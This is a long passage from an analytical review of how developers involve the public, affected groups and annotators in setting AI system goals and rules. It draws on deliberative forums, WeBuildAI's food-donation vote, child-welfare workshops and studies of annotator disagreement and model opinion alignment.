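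According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Commenters could therefore respond to the complete text before it was used to train any model, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's participants could do.

People who comment on a long corporate document are a self-selected and probably extreme sample, with many lawyers, researchers and campaigners. They may find contradictions that a thousand survey participants would overlook, but the number of comments for or against a rule doesn't show how popular it is. Commenters also respond to options that Microsoft has already drawn up. The draft gives human control priority over capability and autonomy, so someone who would have started from another value has to argue against a finished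 structure. Microsoft could best show that the comments had influence by publishing the revised text next to the draft, with the comments that led to each change and its reasons for rejecting the others.

### Discussion before judgment

Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects couldn't discuss the questions with each other, and both research teams say more deliberation would be an improvement. Meta had already tried deliberation in October 2023, when it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum about chatbots for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

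The forum used Deliberative Polling, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants answer a questionnaire, read a briefing with arguments on each side, and discuss the proposals in small groups. They then question experts and answer the questionnaire again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows how far opinions moved, and a control group that answers twice without deliberating helps show how much they would have moved anyway.

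By the end of the forum, majorities in all four countries accepted that chatbots may draw on a user's past conversations and may seem human, provided that users know about it. This condition is more useful to a developer than a simple yes or no because it points to something the product has to do. In a Deliberative Poll, however, the organizers write the proposals in advance, so participants can weigh such a condition but have little chance to add their own. The forum could also only advise Meta, and its results record what participants thought but not what the company did with their views.

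In 2025 the Stanford lab announced a joint forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. The Collective Intelligence Project was an adviser. Sharing a forum spreads the cost and makes it harder for one company to choose questions that suit it. But unless each company states separately what it will do, each can more easily leave it to the others to respond to the public's input.

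The Collective Intelligence Project has also run Global Dialogues since 2024. Each round asks about 1,000 people from dozens of countries for their views on AI. Participants answer open questions and then vote on one another's answers, so they encounter other people's reasoning without a long discussion. In a 2025 round on relationships with AI, about a third of participants said they had at some point felt that a chatbot might be conscious. Few developers would have thought to include that topic in a list of rules for the public to vote on. The dialogues are not part of any one company's process for changing a model, so developers can use the results but don't have to respond to them.

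### OpenAI's grants of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI started a program that offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic decisions about AI behavior. Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and the program produced several ways of combining discussion with rule-writing. In its review, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company reported that many participants became more hopeful about the public's ability to guide AI after deliberating. Many teams also found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. This is a reason to repeat consultations and to be cautious about any shift that researchers measure without a control group.

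One grant went to Andrew Konya, Lisa Schirch, Colin Irwin and Aviv Ovadya, who describe their work in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). They worked with the American public to write guidelines on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Participants answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. Software found points on which different groups agreed, and GPT-4 turned these into draft clauses. Experts and members of the public revised the draft, and the public then voted on the result.

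Overall, 75% to 81% of participants supported the finished guidelines, and support was at least 70% in every group the researchers examined by age, gender, religion, race, education or party. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 study, the final vote provides evidence that people accept the text that others derived from their answers, but it does not establish that they would like the way a model applies that text.

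Another grant supported the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit that used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. The chatbot helped each person put into words the value behind their answer, and participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman, 2024) reports that about 89% felt well represented by the process, and a similar share thought the outcome was fair even if their own value did not come first. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although the organizers had not labeled anyone an expert. The risk is that a chatbot that helps people express their values can also influence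 what they say.

### Public goals, expert rules

Members of the public can say what they want from a chatbot that talks to someone in distress, but most don't know which sentences help. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya, Ovadya and colleagues therefore have the public set objectives, experts write rules for achieving them, and a model score answers by those rules. A developer can use the scores to train a model, check it before release or monitor it afterwards.

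The team tested the procedure on three kinds of request related to mental health. It gathered objectives and held votes on them much as in the earlier project, and the ones it kept had the support of at least 96% of the US public, give or take two points. Mental health experts then wrote the rules. To test the rules, the researchers compared the model's scores with experts' judgments of how well various answers met the objectives. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The scores reached 0.96 for separating good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

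This is the clearest division of labor of these procedures, and it makes mistakes easier to trace. If a model follows its rules and people still come to harm, the experts can revise the rules without asking the public to vote again on the goals. But the 96% applies only to the goals. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should help a suicidal user stay safe. The procedure leaves experts to decide whether the chatbot should alert emergency services against the user's wishes, because that is a question about means, but it is also a dispute about privacy and autonomy. Experts who find such a rule should send it back to the public.

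### What each method brings out

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a message persuading his father to vote for a certain candidate, and mentions that his father worries about his pension. The methods would produce different evidence about what the chatbot should do.

A vote on principles would probably show large majorities for "The AI should be impartial" and for "The AI should be as helpful as possible". Both could enter a constitution, leaving the model to choose between them when they conflict. Votes are good at revealing shared values and raising subjects that staff had left out, such as accessibility in Anthropic's experiment, but they are poor at settling conflicts between values that the same people hold.

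Rankings force participants to choose. If most of them rank an answer containing the message above a refusal, the developer learns that they value helpfulness more in this case, but not whether they would in others. They might have chosen differently if the sender had been a campaign writing to thousands of pensioners, or if the message had contained a false claim, and the developer can find out only by showing them those versions too. Whoever selects the examples therefore has as much influence over the outcome as someone who writes the options for a vote.

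In a deliberation, somebody can raise the case of the campaign. Participants might conclude that helping one man write to his father is acceptable but mass targeting is not, and explain where they would draw the line. This is close to the distinction that OpenAI's staff made on the participants' behalf. However, the group then differs from the public in an important way, because most people have not spent hours considering the question. Its conclusions indicate what the public might think if it were better informed, and a poorly balanced briefing can bias them toward the organizer's views.

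A developer can use the methods in sequence, first collecting statements and votes to learn what matters to people, then using rankings to find the cases where shared principles break down. A smaller group can deliberate about those cases and recommend a rule, using safety and misuse evidence that only company reviewers would otherwise consider. Before training a model on the rule, the developer should show it to a new sample of people, along with answers from a model that follows it, because people may approve of a rule's wording but dislike how a model applies it.

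## Setting a system's goals with one affected group

When a system mainly affects one group, such as the families that a child protection agency investigates, an organizer can spend hours with a few members of that group instead of collecting short answers from thousands of people. The work usually starts with interviews about how people deal with the problem now. Participants then attend workshops where they respond to concrete cases, such as which of two shelters should get a delivery of food, because almost everyone agrees that a system should be fair but people disagree about specific decisions. A prototype shows them what their requests would lead to. Finally, someone has to translate what they said into an objective or feature of the system, or into a decision not to build it.

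The feature an affected group most wants may not involve AI. Food Rescue Hero, a nonprofit that runs software for charities distributing surplus food, asked these charities what would help them distribute it faster and more fairly. Every charity's top request was to see the recipients on a map instead of in a list. People who oppose a system altogether were often not invited to help design it. Stapleton and colleagues describe how parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organized to block an algorithm for identifying children at risk of ending up in the juvenile justice system.

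### A food charity whose stakeholders voted through models

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let stakeholders set the objective. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop calls the charity with food about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. A dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day and often made the convenient choice, so 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more fairly could mean longer drives, because donors tend to be in wealthier areas. Data alone can't determine how much extra driving a delivery to a poorer neighborhood is worth.

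The participants were all three staff members who oversaw the matching of donations, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All but the three staff members answered an e-mail from the charity, and the researchers paid $10 an hour. All but one of the participants were white, and everyone who reported their education had been to college. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the deliveries to weigh the effects on everyone else. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead.

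From earlier interviews, the researchers chose eight factors that people had often mentioned and for which reliable data existed. These were travel time, the recipient's size, the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighborhood, the time since its last donation, its total over three months, and the type of food. Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients and chose which should get a donation. Software estimated from these choices how much weight the person gave to each factor. If *x* lists one recipient's values on the factors and β*ᵢ* lists the weights of person *i*, the recipient's score is β*ᵢ* · *x*, and

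P(person *i* prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ(β*ᵢ* · *x* − β*ᵢ* · *y*).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and with suitable scaling a lead of 1 means the person would pick that recipient about 84% of the time. The reward models used to train chatbots work nearly the same way, but they usually pool everyone's choices into one set of scores. Here each person had a separate model, so the disagreements remained when the models voted.

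In a second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor. Many then answered more questions to retrain their first model. They then compared the two models' choices on 50 new pairs, without knowing which model was which, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten of 15 picked the model that had learned from their choices. Among the 14 with complete results, the learned models matched an average of 83% of each person's own answers, while the handwritten rules matched 78%. For one volunteer, the learned model matched only 56%, slightly better than chance.

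The two methods sometimes brought out different values. One staff member gave priority to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She kept the learned model because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter kept his handwritten rules, although they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he believed that policy should follow from principles. Since the values people express depend partly on the method used, an organizer should at least show them the results of both, as this team did.

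For every donation, each model ranks the possible recipients and awards points by rank. A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final choice. Participants also proposed how to divide the vote among the groups, on average giving staff 46%, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since the groups differed in size, each staff member's model had about 15% of the vote and each recipient organization's about 3%. Participants justified the larger share for staff by saying that staff knew the whole operation, but it gave the charity nearly half the vote. Eight people dropped out before they could check their models, but the system still counted those models' votes.

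The researchers tested the result on records of 1,760 donations from five months of 2018:

| Measure | Dispatchers' actual choices | The models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
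| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

On these records, fairness and distance did not conflict as feared, because the dispatchers had been doing worse than necessary on both. But this was a simulation, which accounted for opening hours and the types of food each recipient accepted but not for full refrigerators or unanswered phones. It also compared the models only with busy dispatchers and with random choice, which spread donations even more evenly (32 on the inequality scale) but did not favor poorer areas. The test shows that the algorithm was good, but participation may not be the reason, because a formula written by the staff alone might have done just as well.

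The evidence that participation itself had effects comes from the interviews. Staff discovered that some of them had been favoring mid-sized recipients and others large ones. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but only some did. Participants generally trusted the algorithm more because they had helped make it. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

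Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool, Suggested Nonprofits, that 412 Food Rescue now uses, and traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee, the lead author of *WeBuildAI*. The tool screens out recipients that are closed or can't take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have waited longest. It leaves out food insecurity data because they are missing for some areas where the software operates. Several of the factors that participants cared about remain, but the description doesn't mention individual models or votes, so participants apparently no longer have a say in how to balance those factors.

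Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that deliveries to the least-served quarter of the same organization's recipients have doubled since the launch. That is encouraging, but she gives no comparison group, and recipients selected for their low counts would probably have received somewhat more deliveries anyway.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the same kind of vote for AI systems built from models that different people contribute. The researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally, so they did not test the idea.

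### Parents and caseworkers who questioned prediction itself

The food charity's stakeholders broadly shared its aims, but in child protection, many parents see the agency as a threat. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Anna Brown and colleagues worked with an agency and asked families and workers about scenarios tied to particular design choices. The researchers found that distrust of the existing system made people uncomfortable with algorithms, and recommended more transparency and better communication.

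Stapleton and colleagues worked without a child welfare agency and asked whether such agencies should use predictive models at all. They held seven online workshops of four to seven people, including two for parents only, so that parents could speak without caseworkers present. After ten minutes on how the models work, participants spent an hour discussing both what an ideal system for protecting children would do and the pros and cons of prediction. They then had 20 minutes to propose changes. Of the 32 participants who answered a survey question about current models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral.

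Much of the opposition was about what agencies would do with a high score, which a more accurate model would not resolve, even a perfect one. Parents and caseworkers said that agencies tend to punish families who need support, and that a score would bring more families under investigation. One mother whose child had gone into foster care said that, on top of the agency, "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system." Caseworkers expected to be blamed if they overrode a high score and something then went wrong.

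Participants also disputed what the data measure. The head of a private child welfare agency, a former foster child herself, argued that six past cases mean the agency failed to help six times, and reveal nothing about the parents. On this view, a model trained on such records measures the agency rather than the parents, and removing a variable or moving a threshold won't correct that. Others thought the money would do more good if spent on direct aid to families, smaller caseloads or better training.

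If agencies were going to use the models anyway, participants wanted legal limits on that use, regular checks for racial bias and more decisions made by families. Many also wanted the models to exclude demographic data and zip codes, although some researchers recommend using demographic data to reduce disparities. Some participants would have accepted prediction if it were used to offer families childcare or housing. Others feared that this too would bring families to the agency's attention, because the people who provide help often have a duty to report suspected neglect.

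Not all participants rejected prediction. One official thought that a model with the right data could reduce individual bias until larger reforms came. Two workers wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep the tools, while one parent wanted to reform the system and abolish the tools. Participants came largely through a parents' organization and contacts in social work, and only one was a former foster youth. The workshops therefore document these objections and the reasoning behind them, but they don't measure how many families share them.

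The researchers could ask the larger question because they were independent, but they admit that their independence also left agencies with no reason to listen. Brown and colleagues had a better chance of influencing a real tool, but only on a narrower range of choices. Ideally, an agency would ask the larger question itself before it has a supplier or a prototype.

The Situate AI Guidebook is meant to make agencies do this. Anna Kawakami, Amanda Coston and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on the parents' workshops, designed it with 32 people, including agency leaders, developers, frontline workers and community advocates. It sets out questions for an agency to discuss before deciding whether to develop a proposed AI tool. The questions cover the tool's goals and intended use, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and model, and the agency's ability to govern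 it. For example, a team has to explain what problem the tool would solve before debating which variables to include.

This addresses the parents' complaint about timing but not their complaint about power. An agency chooses whether to use the guidebook, runs the discussion and can go ahead despite serious objections. The safeguard would be stronger if a funder or council required written answers before approving the money, and if parents could add questions and publish a dissent.

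### Rules drawn from reactions to examples

Small groups can also write rules for language models. Developers often begin with a list of known harms. For Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind presented in 2022, researchers wrote 23 rules, such as one against pretending to be human, and paid people to try to make the chatbot break them. *STELA* (2024), by Stevie Bergman, Nahema Marchal and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, started instead with discussions among members of four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. The participants discussed sample answers from language models, and the researchers derived rules from their responses.

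A developer's rule typically names something to avoid in every conversation. The STELA discussions also showed why an answer troubled people in a particular position, and brought out expectations they might not have listed if asked for principles. This context helps a developer decide how to apply a rule to a new case. But the study only gathered evidence about what people wanted from a model, so it can't show that a model trained on their rules would treat them better.

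Professionals, too, may find it easier to correct an example than to state a standard. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was developing a chatbot to answer questions using its articles. In a first workshop, four senior editors asked for reliable sources and a tone that suited younger readers. These requests were too vague to implement. For a second workshop, four editors (three of them from the first) each chose three of 20 real answers from the prototype and edited them as they would an article. The group then turned the corrections into a shared list of rules.

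One user asked about train departures, and the chatbot described the history and geography of the stations before explaining that an encyclopedia was the wrong place to ask. Cases like this led to the rule that every answer should open with a summary. Every statement in another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was true, but the editors thought that giving too little context could reinforce prejudice.

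The researchers then showed the editors four answers Claude had generated from prompts meant to push the limits of style. One prompt asked for social-media language with emojis, and another for the voice of a middle-school student's friend. The editors disliked all four and discovered firm views they had not put into words before. They did not want the chatbot to address readers directly, guess what they knew or use figurative language. The final standard contains five values, such as not talking down to the reader, and twelve rules. The developers changed the prototype to match, mainly through its instructions and limits on its output format, and replaced its chatty style with an impersonal one.

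The result resembles an encyclopedia article more than a conversation, although the project was meant to reach young people and others without an academic background. The editors accepted that this might lose them some readers, but no readers took part in the workshops to say whether they agreed with that choice. Management put more emphasis on accessibility than the editors did. Enni and colleagues suggest that editors should set the limits of responsible answers and that others should help decide how the chatbot answers within those limits. They concede that the editors had influence but no power, since management owns the project and can override the standard. They propose that editors become co-owners, that changes to the standard require a formal editorial process, and that editors regularly review the chatbot's answers.

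### What gets lost on the way into a model

All these projects relied on someone to convert conversation into a form developers could use. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 such people, whom they call participation brokers, for *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*. Brokers decide who takes part and in what, then turn the contributions into datasets, models or advice.

The brokers described losing much of what people had said when they labeled data. Participants wanted to talk about their problems, but the conversation narrowed to the categories that a classification model needed. One broker said that "sometimes the community just doesn't want to engage that way." Training can help, for example by explaining why a model needs photographs of an object in different lighting. But it mainly teaches participants to supply what the model needs, and the brokers still decide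 which categories exist.

In one of the child welfare workshops, a mother described calling a domestic violence hotline for help and losing her child to foster care. In a training set, her account might become one earlier report and one placement, both of which would raise her predicted risk. The record would omit her main point, that she had asked for help and the agency's response had made things worse. A caseworker reading her file could at least notice the order of events and ask about it.

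Most brokers gave priority to a system's intended users and found it hard to involve anyone else it affected. One broker working on a diagnostic tool said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms and hoped only for more transparency. Several brokers used working demonstrations to help people imagine what a model could do. Demonstrations make discussion easier, but Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that they can also rule out the option of not using machine learning before anyone has discussed it.

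The interviews cover only the brokers' side. Since the researchers looked for projects with a reputation for collaboration, the losses in ordinary projects are probably greater. Many brokers preferred to involve people in evaluating a model, where those people could judge its results in their own terms. In some projects, local experts decided whether the model was good enough to use. Evaluation preserves more of what people know than labeling does, but the system's goal is usually fixed by then.

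A project in Montréal gives a rough measure of the loss. According to *The urban right to AI*, 30 community organizations contributed 634 concepts of what makes a public space inclusive, which the project reduced to six criteria. People then compared thousands of pairs of generated images on these criteria, and the researchers used the comparisons to adjust an image model. When residents judged the results, they preferred the adjusted model 700 times and the original 300 times, and they were neutral 1,100 times. The adjusted model therefore won 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference, but only a third of all judgments. The thesis treats the neutral answers as a finding that calls for discussion. A developer who discarded them could report a clear success even though more than half of the judgments favored neither model.

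### How far a small group's findings reach

The obvious objection to all this work is that a few dozen people can't speak for thousands. It is right about numbers. Even if the 32 people surveyed in the child welfare workshops had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 19 who disagreed would be about 17 percentage points, and they were not a random sample. How well small groups do at discovering problems is a separate matter. If a share *p* of the affected people have a certain concern, a random group of *n* people will include nobody who has it with probability

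(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

A random group of 12 people would miss a concern that 20% of people share only 7% of the time. It would miss a concern that 5% share 54% of the time, and even a group of 35 would miss it 17% of the time. Real groups do worse, since people who come through the same organization tend to have had similar experiences, and someone may keep a concern private. An organizer can reduce both problems by recruiting a second group through a different route and continuing until new groups raise few new concerns.

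Some findings do not depend on how many people raise them. If one parent points out that the records measure the agency's conduct, the argument is as sound as if a thousand parents had made it, and the developers have to answer it. Without a small group of affected people, the goal is usually set by an even smaller group of developers and officials who will never receive a score. This is a strong reason to hear the affected group before setting a goal, but it does not justify letting that group accept a system on everyone else's behalf.

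*WeBuildAI* is most exposed to the objection because it relied on numbers. Apart from three staff members, the people whose models were used in the vote were volunteers who happened to answer the charity's e-mail, and six others might have weighted poverty and distance differently. The charity could test how much this matters by removing one person's model at a time and counting how many recommendations change. If removing one model changes many of them, the charity should recruit more people before relying on the vote.

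## Choosing who labels and rates the data

Annotators' answers can determine what a system treats as abusive, safe or helpful. Most developers merge these answers before or during training, whereas the food charity in Pittsburgh kept a separate model of each participant's choices.

### How several answers become one label

To make a label, a developer writes a question with instructions, shows an example to several annotators and combines their answers. Most projects use only three to five annotators per conversation, as Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues note in *DICES Dataset* (2023). For a yes-or-no question, the developer usually takes the majority's answer and trains the model on it as if it were a fact.

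Annotators disagree because some are careless, some texts are ambiguous, and some instructions leave a key word undefined. People with different experiences can also read the same sentence carefully and judge it differently. Majority voting works well against careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but it also discards considered minority views. A developer can reduce disagreement by giving annotators a detailed definition of abuse, but then whoever wrote the definition largely decides what counts as abuse.

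Suppose 10 annotators judge a remark about an ethnic group that three of them belong to. All three call it abusive, and the other seven do not.

| What the developer keeps | Result | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Not abusive | Remarks like this are acceptable |
| Share of votes | 30% abusive | People disagree about remarks like this |
| Votes by group | 3 of 3 in the targeted group, 0 of 7 others | The people it targets object to it |

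If three unrelated people had objected instead, the majority label and the share of votes would be the same. If the three objectors were randomly distributed among the ten, all three would belong to the targeted group only once in 120 times. Such coincidences will still occur in a dataset of thousands of remarks, so a developer should look for a pattern across many remarks.

Real projects often lose even more. If the group makes up 10% of the annotators and five people judge each remark, 59% of remarks will have no annotator from the group, and its members will form a majority on fewer than 1%. Even if they objected to every remark about them, almost all of those remarks would still appear in the dataset as harmless.

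The three annotators may still be wrong, just as supporters of a political party might agree that every criticism of it is abusive. The targeted group has a stronger claim when its members recognize a coded insult that others miss, or when they will bear the consequences if the remark stays online. The developer has to decide how much weight to give such reasons, which it can't do if it has kept only the majority label.

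### Who disagrees about abuse and safety

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran two online studies with Americans. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 social media posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. For posts that were prejudiced against Black people, the first study found these associations with ratings of offensiveness:

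| Annotator's trait | Association |
|---|---|
| Scores higher on a scale of racist beliefs | r = −0.51 |
| Believes that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be free | r = −0.39 |
| Is politically conservative | r = −0.37 |
| Is a woman rather than a man | d = 0.32 |
| Is Black rather than white | d = 0.30 |

Here *r* is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and *d* is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about 26% of the variation in people's average ratings, and race accounts for roughly 1%. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants rated them 3.59, so both groups found them offensive.

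Beliefs therefore mattered much more than race. However, the scale partly measures whether someone denies that racial inequality exists. That is close to measuring whether they recognize racism when they see it, so a strong correlation between the two is less surprising than it looks.

In the second study, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, as more offensive and more racist than other annotators did. The researchers had expected Black and white annotators to differ too, but found no significant difference. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore not be enough to stop a filter from flagging the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest explicitly including people who speak or understand it.

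They also tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On the prejudiced posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale (r = 0.29) than with those of people who scored low (r = 0.17). The difference just missed statistical significance, and they call this part of the work a pilot.

DICES, a dataset from Aroyo and colleagues at Google, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. For one part, 123 Americans of various ages and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging the conversation unsafe.

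The company's safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. But the questions also covered company policy, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand, which lay people may not see as a safety issue. A developer that treats the experts as correct by definition can't tell which explanation is right.

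*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the Black raters, 16 of 23 called this unsafe, compared with nine of 25 White raters. Most of the full pool of 104 raters called it unsafe, but a pool of only the White raters would not have reached that majority.

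This example is not typical. Across 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, the researchers found no clear effect of race on its own, but they did find clear effects for combinations of traits. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. The dataset had only 24 raters classed as Asian and 46 as South Asian, including both men and women, so these estimates could easily change with a new group of raters.

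### How much identity explains

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn how different people rate texts. They combined five datasets on subjects such as offensiveness and politeness, which together contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. Telling the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions a little, and giving it the annotator's ID number improved them far more. Neither helped with annotators whose ratings it had not seen in training. The demographic details had been useful mainly for people with an unusual combination of traits, because the combination effectively identified them.

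In a dataset on sexism, 92% of the variation in labels came from differences between tweets, according to *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025). Demographic traits and random error together accounted for the other 8%. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. Both results can be true if most tweets are clearly sexist or clearly not, and groups disagree about the borderline ones.

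Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, looked for effects of annotators' demographic traits on their ratings in four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language, with more than 205,000 ratings. Their method accounts for some annotators being generally stricter than others. In the two datasets they analyzed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own, but some traits mattered for particular texts. In one dataset, hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, with annotators from many countries, women seemed to react more strongly than men to slurs related to prostitution.

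They also split the annotators of the international dataset into two halves with a similar demographic mix. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A developer who replaces one pool of annotators with a demographically similar one can therefore get different labels.

In the largest dataset, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both judgments are nearly the same as the rating itself, so they do little to explain why people disagree.

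Balancing the whole pool by age, race and gender is thus a fairly weak safeguard. Matching annotators to texts would be more effective. Maurer and colleagues suggest, for example, that many women from different backgrounds should label texts with slurs aimed at women. A developer could start with a few annotators per text, find the texts that they disagree on or that mention a particular group, and spend the rest of the budget on more labels from people with relevant experience.

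### Choosing a jury

A developer who has kept each annotator's labels can decide afterwards whose judgments should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for doing this. It learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, using the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups they belong to. The developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men, with three of the twelve Black. The software picks annotators from the dataset who fit that makeup, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result.

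On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. A version of the new model that used only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and the full version, which also used information about the individual annotators, was off by 0.61. This fits the later finding that information about the individual helps more than demographic traits do. The standard classifier's error was largest for Black annotators, at 1.12, and the new model reduced it to 0.65.

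The researchers asked 18 online community moderators to each design a jury and could analyze 16 of the juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original dataset implied. They reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments on which the annotators had disagreed more.

In the worked example, the jury's verdict depends on how its ratings are combined as well as on who its members are. The system classifies a comment as toxic if the average rating is at least 1, which means "slightly toxic". If the three targeted annotators gave the remark a 4 and the other seven gave it a 0, the average would be 1.2. The remark would then be classified as toxic, although the same ten people cleared it by majority vote, because an average reflects how strongly the three objected.

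In this kind of jury, software predicts each member's judgment, so members can't persuade one another or object when a prediction is wrong. The developer picks the jury and could fill it with racists. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries. They also warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. The method shows whose judgments count, but people outside the company gain power only if they help decide who is on the jury.

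### Whose opinions a chatbot reflects

A chatbot writes free text, so finding out whose views it reflects takes a different test. In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues created OpinionQA for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using questions from surveys of the American public. They compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people who had chosen it. For a question with *N* answers in a natural order,

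similarity = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

where *W* measures how far one set of answers would have to shift to match the other. Suppose 50% of the public are very worried about something, 30% somewhat and 20% not at all, while a model's probabilities are 80%, 20% and 0%. The cumulative shares differ by 0.3 after the first answer and 0.2 after the second, so *W* is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.75.

The opinions expressed by models of the time differed from those of the US public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback had moved some of them toward the views of liberal and well-educated people. The same year, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, which made a similar comparison using international surveys. The model they tested answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries.

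Multiple-choice tests of this kind have serious weaknesses. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner found in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) that many models favored options because of their position or letter, such as "A". When they shuffled the options to correct for this, the models' responses came close to random. A model can also choose one option when forced to and express a different view in ordinary conversation. A high score is not always desirable either, since people may want a chatbot to be impartial, as participants in Anthropic's 2023 consultation did.

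*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by using everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. The Meta-led team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each request, people chose among four answers from language models: one model's default answer and three that the team had selected to express different values. The answers differed in whether they leaned toward tradition and religion or toward reason and social change, and in whether they gave priority to security or personal autonomy. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify their answers.

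People's answers varied widely within every country, but almost all of the models' English answers leaned toward reason and autonomy. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the range of those English answers. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted toward tradition and security.

The 41% comes from placing people and models on only two scales of values, and it leaves out cases in which people preferred a model's default answer, so it is not an approval rating. GPT-4o's classifications were right 80% to 91% of the time on answers whose values the researchers already knew. Newer models have since replaced those in the test. Still, the result is harder to dismiss than a survey score because it concerns the kind of text people ask chatbots for.

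Embedding models, which researchers often use to group comments from the public, need a different test. These models turn texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. For *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026), Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues asked six experts to arrange statements about Danish policy on a canvas, with similar ones near each other, and compared the results with the arrangements of 32 embedding models.

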